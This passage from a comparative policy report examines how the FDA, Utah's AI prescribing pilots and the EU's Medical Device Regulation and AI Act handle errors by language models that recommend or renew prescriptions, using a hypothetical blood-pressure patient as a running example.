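The fourth condition is the most important for language models. It requires that the professional be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation (statute quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software works and how they tested it, and that the software flag missing patient data.

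A language model can easily print reasons for its suggestion, but it generates them the same way it generates the suggestion, and they may not reflect what produced that suggestion. A doctor can still check whether the reasons are true. If the model proposes valsartan, cites a guideline the doctor can open and shows the readings it used, the doctor can check the suggestion against both. A warning that the record doesn't mention pregnancy would help even more. But none of this would reveal a high potassium result that the model's summary left out.

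The condition also depends on what the maker intends, so a product can satisfy it even if busy doctors accept every suggestion. The FDA has tried to narrow this gap by discussing automation bias, particularly where a doctor has little time to decide. According to Covington, critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote and was holding back useful software. The critics have a point, since the statute doesn't mention automation bias, but Congress's exemption only makes sense if doctors actually review the recommendations.

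Software that meets all four conditions can be sold without FDA review, so a hospital that buys it gets no official measure of its error rate. A Chinese hospital that installs a general model with no medical claim is in a similar position.

### Clearance routes and planned changes

A device usually reaches the market by one of three routes. The maker of a moderate-risk device normally files a 510(k) notification showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, and makers can then use it as the comparison for later products. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

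The FDA's public list contains about 1,450 AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most came through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, which adds that the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, disagrees in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), citing the FDA's clearance on 23 December 2025 of UpDoc, a product with a language model.

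The disagreement may be about what to count. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a model that talks to the patient under a clinician's supervision, while a fixed protocol of conventional rules limits the medical decision. A reviewer can test those rules in the usual way, so the clearance gives little indication of how the FDA would treat a model that chooses drugs freely.

Some products with generative AI avoid the process. In 2024, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the device maker Dexcom built generative AI into the glucose sensors it sells without a prescription. The feature analyses users' data to give wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it needed no premarket submission. The FDA's pilot programme, TEMPO, also exempts some digital health devices from premarket authorisation.

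A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission. To avoid repeated submissions, a maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each change must pass and how the changes affect risk. If a later version stays within the plan, the maker can release it without a new submission.

For example, the maker of a drug-interaction checker might plan to retrain it every three months. The plan could bar the release of any new version that missed more interactions or gave more false alarms than the old one. Under China's 2022 guideline, by contrast, the maker of an AI device would have to register a major algorithm update before releasing it.

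Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first of these plans to 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law and the FDA issued formal guidance. The plans suit changes that a maker can describe in advance, but the effects of switching to a new language model are hard to predict.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

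On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The agency leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. It asked 26 questions in the paper and accepted comments until 19 October.

Formal rules may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. Until formal rules are issued, individual decisions such as the UpDoc clearance will show companies what the FDA expects.

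#### Two scales of risk

The FDA would rate each function of a product on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts. Information that points to no particular action, such as a cardiovascular risk score, rates lowest. Information that directs an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care, rates higher. Software that acts under a clinician's supervision rates higher still, and software that acts alone rates highest. The second scale measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

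Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash rates low overall. Advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose rates high, even though the software only provides information. For software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rate below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would base the amount of evidence it expected on these ratings, and would not expect more just because a product contained a language model.

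Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a product's rating, because the FDA would judge what the output leads people to do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) also draws attention to both false alarms and false reassurance. A chatbot that sends every worried patient to an emergency department causes harm, as does one that reassures a patient having a heart attack. The FDA would assess whole conversations as well as single answers, because a chat can begin with general information about blood pressure and end with an instruction to take another tablet.

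Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA is also concerned that patients recognise errors less well than clinicians do. The agency might therefore consider advice to "add 80 mg of valsartan" more dangerous when a patient receives it than when a doctor does. The concern is reasonable, since most patients don't know that valsartan can harm a fetus, but it assumes that the doctor will read the advice with some care.

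According to Covington, the scheme doesn't help developers decide whether a function is a device, specify how much evidence each combination of ratings would require, or connect the ratings to the three existing device classes. A company could therefore rate its product on both scales without knowing what to file.

#### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA proposes a "competency-based" approach to generative devices, somewhat like the way medicine assesses doctors, who take exams, practise under supervision and remain subject to checks afterwards. A device that accepts open-ended questions has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, just as a doctor can't be tested on every possible patient. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the agency would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model alone. By contrast,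 the main tests for the CAC's filing can take place before a hospital adapts the model.

Testing would start with benchmarks, which are large sets of test cases that involve no patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. The right-hand column shows how they would apply to a hypothetical blood-pressure assistant.

| Element | A possible test |
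|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Does it send a patient who mentions chest pain to emergency care? |
| Staying within scope | Does it refuse to prescribe sleeping pills when a user insists? |
| Expressing uncertainty | Does it admit that "a bit high" is not a reading? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know that valsartan is unsafe in pregnancy? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask whether the patient could be pregnant? |
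| Working with numbers | Does it notice that a reading of 1,520 over 96 is impossible? |
| Communication | Can a patient with little schooling follow its advice? |
| Reliability | Does it give the same answer when the patient rephrases the question? |
| Performance across groups | Does it work as well for people who write in dialect? |
| Acting through other software | Does it ask a person before sending an order it cannot undo? |

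This list covers many more kinds of failure than the sensitivity and specificity of an image reader. It separates knowledge of the pregnancy risk from asking about pregnancy, which is useful given the gaps Niu and colleagues found in models' questioning. It also counts excessive refusal as a failure, so a maker could not pass by building a product that refuses every difficult question.

The results would depend on good questions and fair marking. Public benchmarks may already be in a model's training data, and some are now so easy that every model scores well. The FDA would want makers to set their pass marks in advance and to use judges independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, even if the judge were a language model. Using a language model as the judge makes large tests affordable, but it could have the same weaknesses as the tested model, so human experts would still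 need to check a sample of its marks.

The next step would be clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods. In order of increasing rigour, they are:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it in a working clinic while hiding its output from staff ("shadow" use)
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

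Not every product would need a prospective study. Researchers could test the blood-pressure assistant in shadow use, where doctors don't see its proposals, and compare those proposals with what the doctors prescribed, at no risk to patients. This comparison would not show whether doctors become less careful once they can see the proposals.

Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA also has to decide what to compare the device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports two options, a panel of qualified clinicians and a median clinician. The median clinician is the more forgiving standard but an awkward one for software, because a flaw in a widely used model could affect patients in every hospital that installs it, not just one doctor's patients.

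Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, views much of this as familiar device testing under new names and asks how many cases a test needs, a question the FDA also asks. Detecting rare errors requires very large tests, and a manufacturer that divides its test cases among ten competencies and several patient groups may have few left for each.

#### Monitoring after release

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in the device's inputs or performance. The FDA also asks whether supervisory software could do some of this monitoring.

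Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before its first sale. Monitoring lasts as long as the product is in use and can catch unpredicted failures. Innolitics sells services to device makers, so it has an interest in cheaper market entry, but its point about changing models is sound.

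The trade also exposes patients to some errors before the maker finds them. This may be acceptable for a badly worded summary that a nurse corrects. It is much harder to justify when the software fails to ask about pregnancy, because patients may never trace the harm to the software. Reviewers could find the omission sooner by checking conversations for missing questions instead of waiting for complaints. The case for the trade depends on the type of error and on whether the FDA can remove a product quickly when monitoring reveals problems.

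Monitoring is harder when another company controls the model. A cloud supplier may update the model without the device maker's knowledge, and a plan agreed with the FDA offers little protection against changes the maker did not make. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls would help.

It also proposes a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential details such as the origin of its training data and its known failures in health care. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that their own product is safe. The FDA recognises that developers have limited reason to disclose so much, and those with many customers outside medicine may not take part.

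### What commenters wanted

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Patients, health care providers and device companies all responded (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

One dispute is over who should be responsible for errors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a campaign by provider groups to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, on the grounds that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. A family doctor cannot test a language model on thousands of cases. But a hospital can introduce errors that the developer never sees, for example by connecting the model to an incomplete medication list. Chinese rules for online care put most of the responsibility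 on doctors and hospitals.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is mainly worried about uneven regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports using the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, two companies could rate similar products differently. The Chamber also fears that if a small difference in rating brings much heavier requirements, companies will design their products to stay just below the threshold. This fear is realistic, because China's device classes already give makers a reason to describe advice as measurement.

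The Chamber objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It compares a tool that collects points to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The risks clearly differ, but the FDA's scales could already separate the two tools, since only the second directs an action. The objection is weaker where a patient can act on the output at once, because no clinician would check it for errors first.

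The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it says implies general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to refer a patient. In practice this is close to what the FDA's ten elements would measure. The difference would matter more if a company advertised a good overall score as proof that its product was as competent as a doctor.

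### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates "regulatory mitigation agreements", which let companies test AI while state agencies relax particular rules for a limited time. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions earlier agreements for a teenage mental health app and for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

In January 2026 the Office announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to let software renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The software checks that the patient is in Utah, retrieves the prescription history and asks screening questions. If the answers raise no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. TownLift's *Utah's new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain medicines,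 ADHD medicines and injections.

A separate agreement with Legion Health followed in April. It covers renewals of a limited set of psychiatric medicines, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026).

Nolla Health went further in October 2026, when its software began to issue initial prescriptions. The software treats only acne and can choose only from a short list of topical medicines. Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

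| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew an existing prescription | Issue a new prescription |
| Review at the start | A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Next stage | None | A doctor checks prescriptions after the fact, up to the 500th patient |
| Continuing review | Random sample of about 10% | Weekly sample |
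| Price to the patient | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |

*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore, is the source for the Doctronic review stages and fee. Starting with renewals makes sense because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. A new acne prescription requires more judgement, but a short list of skin treatments limits the harm from a wrong choice.

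The staged review should catch common errors and will probably miss many rare ones. Suppose the software makes a particular dangerous error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, and doctors recognise it whenever they see it. The chance that the error appears at least once during the period of full review is:

- Doctronic, 250 renewals in one drug class: 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%
- Nolla, 500 patients with one prescription each: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

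An error that occurred once in 50 renewals would almost certainly appear among Doctronic's first 250. An error that occurred once in 1,000 would probably not appear until the sampling stage, when a doctor would review only about one renewal in ten. If the software then made 10,000 renewals, it would make that error about ten times, and a doctor would see about one of them.

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what happened in the other 1%, because a reasonable difference over treatment counts the same as a dangerous error. The pilots should produce more useful figures, such as how often the reviewing doctors would have refused a prescription and how many patients later needed other care.

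#### What Utah can and cannot waive

Choosing treatments and prescribing medication are normally part of the practice of medicine, which Utah reserves for licensed professionals. Dinsmore considers this the chief legal concern about the Doctronic pilot. The agreements address it by relaxing specified state rules. The contract with Nolla's parent company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is based on section 13-72-401 of the Utah Code. The state's professional licensing division is a party to the contract, which runs for 12 months from launch and covers only the service that Nolla proposed.

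The contract is expressly not an endorsement of the software. Nolla must still obey every federal, state and local law that the contract does not waive, and a patient physically injured by the software can still sue under those laws. This protects patients, but anyone who sues would have to show what went wrong inside the software.

Utah cannot waive federal device law. Software that prescribes directly for patients doesn't fit the decision-support exemption, which covers only recommendations to professionals. It also seems to belong near the independent end of the FDA's proposed scale. The FDA appears not to have said publicly whether it regards the Utah products as devices, or whether it would enforce its rules against them. Its strep throat example suggests only that it would assess autonomous prescribing by risk.

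It is also unclear whether federal law allows software to prescribe. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. Utah could argue that states decide who is licensed and that its agreement gives the software enough authority. An opponent could reply that relaxing a licensing rule does not make software a licensed practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner if a state authorised it and the FDA had authorised the device. The bill suggests that at least its sponsor doubted whether current law clearly allows this.

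### The blood-pressure patient in Utah

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure lives in Salt Lake City and needs more amlodipine. Amlodipine is a common medicine for a chronic condition, so Doctronic's list probably includes it. The software could find her old prescription, ask its questions and send the renewal to a pharmacy. Chinese rules for online care would forbid this.

Her remark that her readings are "a bit high lately" makes the renewal less routine. The software should ask for her readings and refer her to a clinician if they show poor control. If it just renewed the tablets, the prescription would match the old one and might look correct in a later review, but her blood pressure would remain too high.

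Neither pilot would let software add valsartan, because Doctronic's covers only renewals and Nolla's covers only acne. A licensed prescriber would have to make that decision, though state law generally allows software to prepare the order for the prescriber to approve. An American doctor could therefore sign a model's draft with much less legal doubt than a doctor at a Chinese internet hospital could. An American doctor who approved valsartan without asking about pregnancy could still face a malpractice claim or state discipline.

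Whether the model is a device under federal law would depend partly on who sees its suggestion. If it reads the record and shows a doctor several options, alongside the guideline and the patient's readings, its maker can fairly argue that it is not a device. That argument is weaker if the model analyses a stream of readings from the patient's home monitor, or gives the doctor a finished order with no reasons. If the app tells the patient herself to add 80 mg a day, it is probably a device, and the FDA's proposed scales would rate it as directing an action with potentially severe consequences.

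The FDA may not have reviewed the product that takes the readings either. In January 2026 the agency also revised its policy on general wellness products, and it will not focus on those that measure blood pressure if they meet certain criteria, according to National Law Review. The woman might enter a reading from a wristband of this kind, and the model might propose a second drug because of it. A careful doctor would ask how she took the reading and have her repeat it with an arm cuff before prescribing anything.

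## The European Union: device certification and the AI Act

The European Union regulates medical AI mainly as a product. Its Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, determines whether software needs independent review before sale. The AI Act, a 2024 law that covers every sector, will add duties on human oversight and accuracy. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those duties to August 2028 for medical devices. Each member state decides who may prescribe.

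### Rule 11 and notified bodies

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. For most class I devices, the maker declares compliance itself. For higher classes, the maker must involve a notified body before it can add the CE mark that allows sale across the EU. The European Commission describes notified bodies as independent third parties. Most are private organisations that national authorities designate and device makers pay. In China and the United States, a government agency usually decides whether a device can be sold.

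Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software:

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Giving information used in decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
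| Any other medical purpose | I |

The first row covers almost any program that helps a doctor choose a treatment, so most clinical decision support software needs assessment by a notified body. *Deciphering Rule 11*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, describes the wording as potentially very broad, although official guidance from 2019 appears to soften it.

In the blood-pressure case, a literal reading could put software that proposes valsartan in class III, because the drug can kill a fetus. But under the guidance, the class also depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output determines treatment, much as in the FDA's proposed risk scales. If the patient is stable and a doctor makes the decision, the software is probably class IIa or IIb.

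Rule 11 doesn't depend on the type of data. In the EU, a model that proposes valsartan based on the words "a bit high lately" is a device, just like one that reads a blood-pressure monitor. Under China's principles, only the model that reads the monitor clearly qualifies. The MDR also has no equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations that a professional can check independently.

### What the maker must show

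The maker has to manage risk throughout the product's life. In joint guidance with the EU's AI Board, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, says makers should first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide safety information (MDCG, 2025).

For the blood-pressure assistant, safe design could mean that the software cannot propose valsartan until someone has answered the pregnancy question and entered a recent potassium result. An alarm could warn the doctor if either is missing. An instruction in the manual to check every suggestion comes last, so a maker should not rely on it where a design change could prevent the error.

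The maker also needs clinical evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended in the patients it is for. For software, this evidence generally must show that the output has a sound medical connection to the condition, that the software produces it reliably, and that the result is useful in patient care. Class III devices usually need a new clinical trial, but others may not. After sale, the maker must keep collecting data and report serious incidents.

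Notified bodies examine some products in more depth than others, and MDCG confirms that the existing sampling rules also apply to high-risk AI. For class IIa devices, the notified body assesses the technical file of at least one representative device in each category before issuing a certificate. For class IIb, it assesses at least one in each product group, which is narrower than a category. If a company sells several similar assistants, the body may therefore examine only one file in detail at first. This is reasonable for closely related thermometers, but two assistants built on the same language model may fail in different ways if their instructions and data sources differ.

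At least one generative AI product for clinical decisions has received EU device certification. Prof. Valmed, a German assistant built on a large language model, has class IIb certification, which its maker announced in early 2025. It answers health professionals' questions by searching a curated collection of medical documents.

The certificate shows that a language model can be certified under the European system, whereas the NMPA has probably not registered one for diagnosis. Outsiders can learn little from it about how often the product is wrong, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. A hospital should ask the maker for more information before letting doctors use the assistant to choose drugs.

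### General models and the hospitals that adapt them

As in China, intended purpose determines whether software is a medical device. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software companies, explains that the answer depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the product does. Under the MDR's preamble, general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because someone uses it in health care. A developer that makes no medical claim for a general chatbot in its labels, instructions or advertising therefore needs no notified body, even if doctors ask the chatbot about valsartan every day.

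Judging software by its maker's intended purpose works better for a spreadsheet than for a language model. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from the United Kingdom's regulatory test programme, notes that a maker's intent does not always determine a language model's output, especially without guardrails. A program sold to write medical notes might add a likely diagnosis that no one requested. *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices* (Blatti, 2026) examines such borderline tools, which take part in diagnosis without giving the final answer.

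The developer of a general-purpose model still has some duties under the AI Act, such as giving documentation to companies that build on the model. But a company that turns the model into a prescribing assistant and sells it under its own name becomes the manufacturer under the MDR. It will also be the "provider" under Article 25 of the AI Act, because it changed the system's purpose in a way that made it high-risk.

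The new provider may know little about the underlying model, so the Omnibus strengthened Article 25. The original provider will have to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can face a fine if it doesn't. This requirement is much stronger than the voluntary "master file" that the FDA has proposed.

However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a provider can avoid it with a sentence in its terms of use. A company that wanted to build a medical product would then have to negotiate access or choose another model.

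Article 5(5) of the MDR also lets a hospital or other health institution make and use its own device without involving a notified body. The device must still meet the MDR's basic safety requirements, and the institution may not transfer it to another legal entity. The institution must have a suitable quality system and document how it made the device. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, which will become harder as companies get more assistants certified.

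MDCG concludes that such in-house devices are not high-risk under the AI Act, because no notified body assesses them. A hospital that adapts a free model to recommend drugs could therefore avoid outside review and most of the Act's duties, though it may have less expertise than a company that must meet those duties. MDCG acknowledges the inherent risks and promises further guidance.

### What the AI Act adds

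An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. MDCG's table includes class IIa and above in this group but leaves out ordinary class I software. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's account of draft Commission guidelines, seems to contradict this, stating that makers can't avoid high-risk status by self-certifying under class I. The disagreement affects few clinical products now but would affect more if a reform moved software into class I.

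High-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a product's device class. The maker can put the evidence for both laws in a single technical file, and the notified body can assess compliance with both together. Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act are the most relevant to model error.

#### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

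The article requires makers to enable the people overseeing the system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency it calls automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision. For the blood-pressure assistant, a maker might show last year's potassium result beside the proposal for valsartan, or ask the doctor to enter a choice before the model's suggestion appears. Either would probably reduce over-reliance more than a banner reading "AI can make mistakes".

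Article 14 does not require the maker to prove that doctors catch a particular share of errors. A maker could argue that it complies if the doctor is trained and can click "reject". A strict notified body could ask the maker to test whether doctors catch deliberately wrong suggestions, since the MDR already requires makers to reduce errors in use. Experiments are needed to find out whether awareness of automation bias is enough to overcome it.

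#### Accuracy and robustness

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and must perform consistently throughout its life. The maker states in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy it used. The system should cope as far as possible with errors and inconsistencies, such as a blood-pressure reading of 1,520 over 96. It also needs protection against attacks that corrupt its training data or manipulate its inputs.

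The Act sets no minimum accuracy. MDCG explains that makers must test against measures and probability thresholds they have defined in advance, which stops them from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. But makers still choose what to measure, so a published figure may not count omissions, such as failing to ask about pregnancy.

#### What hospitals must do

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". The MDCG distinguishes a deployer from the MDR's "user", the doctor or patient handling the device. In the blood-pressure case, the hospital is the deployer.

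Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and, if it suspects a serious safety risk, suspend use and inform the maker and authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

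A doctor who has the authority to reject a draft but only 20 seconds to read it arguably lacks the "support" that Article 26 requires. The input-data duty could help with the missing potassium result if the hospital failed to connect its laboratory system. It would help less if the model received the result but left it out of the summary, because that would be a failure of the product.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

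| Date | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 | MDR, including Rule 11 | Applies now |
| 2 February 2025 | Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI, relaxed by the Omnibus | Applies now |
| 2 August 2026 | People must know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Applies now |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive | Adopted; about to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device rules can replace AI Act duties | Adopted |
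| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices, including Articles 14, 15 and 26 | Adopted; not yet applicable |
| None yet | Revision of the MDR | Proposal |

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 27 July. MDCG's guidance predates the Omnibus and still gives August 2027 as the date for devices.

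One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards. Makers who follow these technical documents are presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

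A maker that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before August 2028 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. MDCG had counted each unit separately, which would have brought units sold later under the Act. Makers now have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. The exemption is less useful for language models, which developers replace often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

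In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed revising the MDR. The proposal would put some software in lower classes and move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal but added changes. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. The Council, which represents national governments, must also agree, so for now Rule 11 and the current AI Act remain the law.

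### The complaint of double regulation

Device makers object to meeting two sets of rules on risk management, quality systems, documentation and monitoring. Experts at a conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined European framework for AI in health care products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. The official guidance on combining the two laws is unfinished. *New guidance on the interplay between medical device regulations*, a note by the law firm Plesner, describes it as a living document that offers a first set of answers to manufacturers' questions. Notified bodies fear compliance problems without harmonised standards, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, a summary of their position paper.

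Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes that mainly gave Brussels more time. Device makers did gain something, since the Commission must now identify duties it can limit because device law already gives equal protection. But they may not learn which ones until August 2027, a year before they have to comply.

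BEUC, the European consumer federation, criticised the Omnibus proposal in November 2025 as deregulation that would mainly benefit large technology companies. The best argument for keeping both laws for medical devices is that they cover different risks. MDCG writes that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and the Omnibus's preamble lists bias and unpredictable model behaviour among the problems the AI Act is meant to tackle.

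A second risk-management file would add little for patients, and the law already lets makers combine the two. The AI Act's duties on hospitals would be harder to replace, because the MDR mostly regulates makers. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to carry over several AI requirements, including those on oversight and accuracy, but Article 26 is not among them. If legislators treated medical devices the same way, hospitals could lose the duty to give the doctor in charge enough training and support.

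### Prescribing under national law

The CE mark allows a company to sell software across the EU, but does not authorise the software to prescribe. EU rules on cross-border care define a prescription as one issued by a health professional who is legally entitled to do so in the country concerned. A country could let nurses or pharmacists prescribe certain drugs, and the MDR would not prevent it. Software that prescribed on its own would need a basis in national law as well as device certification.

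Suppose the woman with high blood pressure lives in Lyon. A certified assistant could read her record and suggest valsartan. It could also draft a prescription for her doctor, if French law and the software's intended purpose allowed it. EU law has no equivalent of China's ban on automatically generated prescriptions, so the main questions would be whether the software's certificate covers this use and whether the doctor meets French prescribing rules. If her doctor used an ordinary chatbot with no medical claim, the doctor would have the same professional duties, but no notified body would have examined the software.

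### Liability for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

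If valsartan harmed the woman's pregnancy, she could argue that an assistant is defective if it recommends the drug without asking about pregnancy. The maker might reply that the assistant provides information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. This defence looks weak for an AI system built to give advice about a particular patient, but courts have yet to decide such a case under the directive.

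The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to comply, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm claimed. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

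Makers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies someone else's software can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for that product.

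The directive does not replace claims against doctors and hospitals for negligent care, which depend mainly on national law. As in China, evidence could disappear before a patient sues. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs for only six months, unless other law requires longer. The woman generally has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, of the harm, the defect and who is responsible.

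## What each system assumes about model error

Regulators seldom say how often they expect a language model to be wrong, or who they expect to notice. Readers have to infer this from the duties each system imposes, and the people who drafted the rules might not accept every inference.

### What the rules imply

China's practice rules seem to assume that nobody can predict which patients a model will get wrong, so they require a named professional to review every case. A doctor must issue each online prescription in person and a pharmacist must approve it, however good the software becomes. Automatic prescriptions are banned even if the model makes only one mistake in a million. This suggests that the drafters wanted someone to judge each case and answer for it, rather than to keep errors below a certain rate. They were also responding to sham prescriptions, which may have mattered more to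 them than any view of model error.

The FDA assumes makers can measure a product's error once they have stated what the product is for. Its August 2026 discussion paper would match the required evidence to a product's independence and potential harm, so the same error rate might be tolerable in one product but not in another. *Innovating global regulatory frameworks for generative AI in medical devices* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2026) discusses the limits of device frameworks for generative AI and calls for international research on regulating it.

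The European Union treats model error as a product hazard. The maker has to reduce it by design and equip the person in charge to notice the errors that remain. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias, so the legislators recognized that a doctor might read a suggestion without being alert. They appear to believe that the right display, training and support can keep the doctor alert.

| | China's practice rules | United States (FDA) | European Union |
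|---|---|---|---|
| Who must catch the error? | The doctor, then the pharmacist | The maker; for exempt decision support, the clinician | The maker, then the person overseeing the system |
| When? | Before the patient gets the medicine | Mostly before sale, with monitoring afterwards | During design, and again during use |
| On what evidence? | The patient's record and the consultation | Test results for the stated use | A risk file, clinical evidence and declared accuracy |
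| Who answers for it? | Usually the hospital for compensation; the doctor for professional discipline | The maker to the FDA; clinicians and hospitals under state law | The maker for a defective product; clinicians and hospitals under national law |

The EU column includes AI Act duties that will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and the FDA has not finalized its proposals for generative AI.

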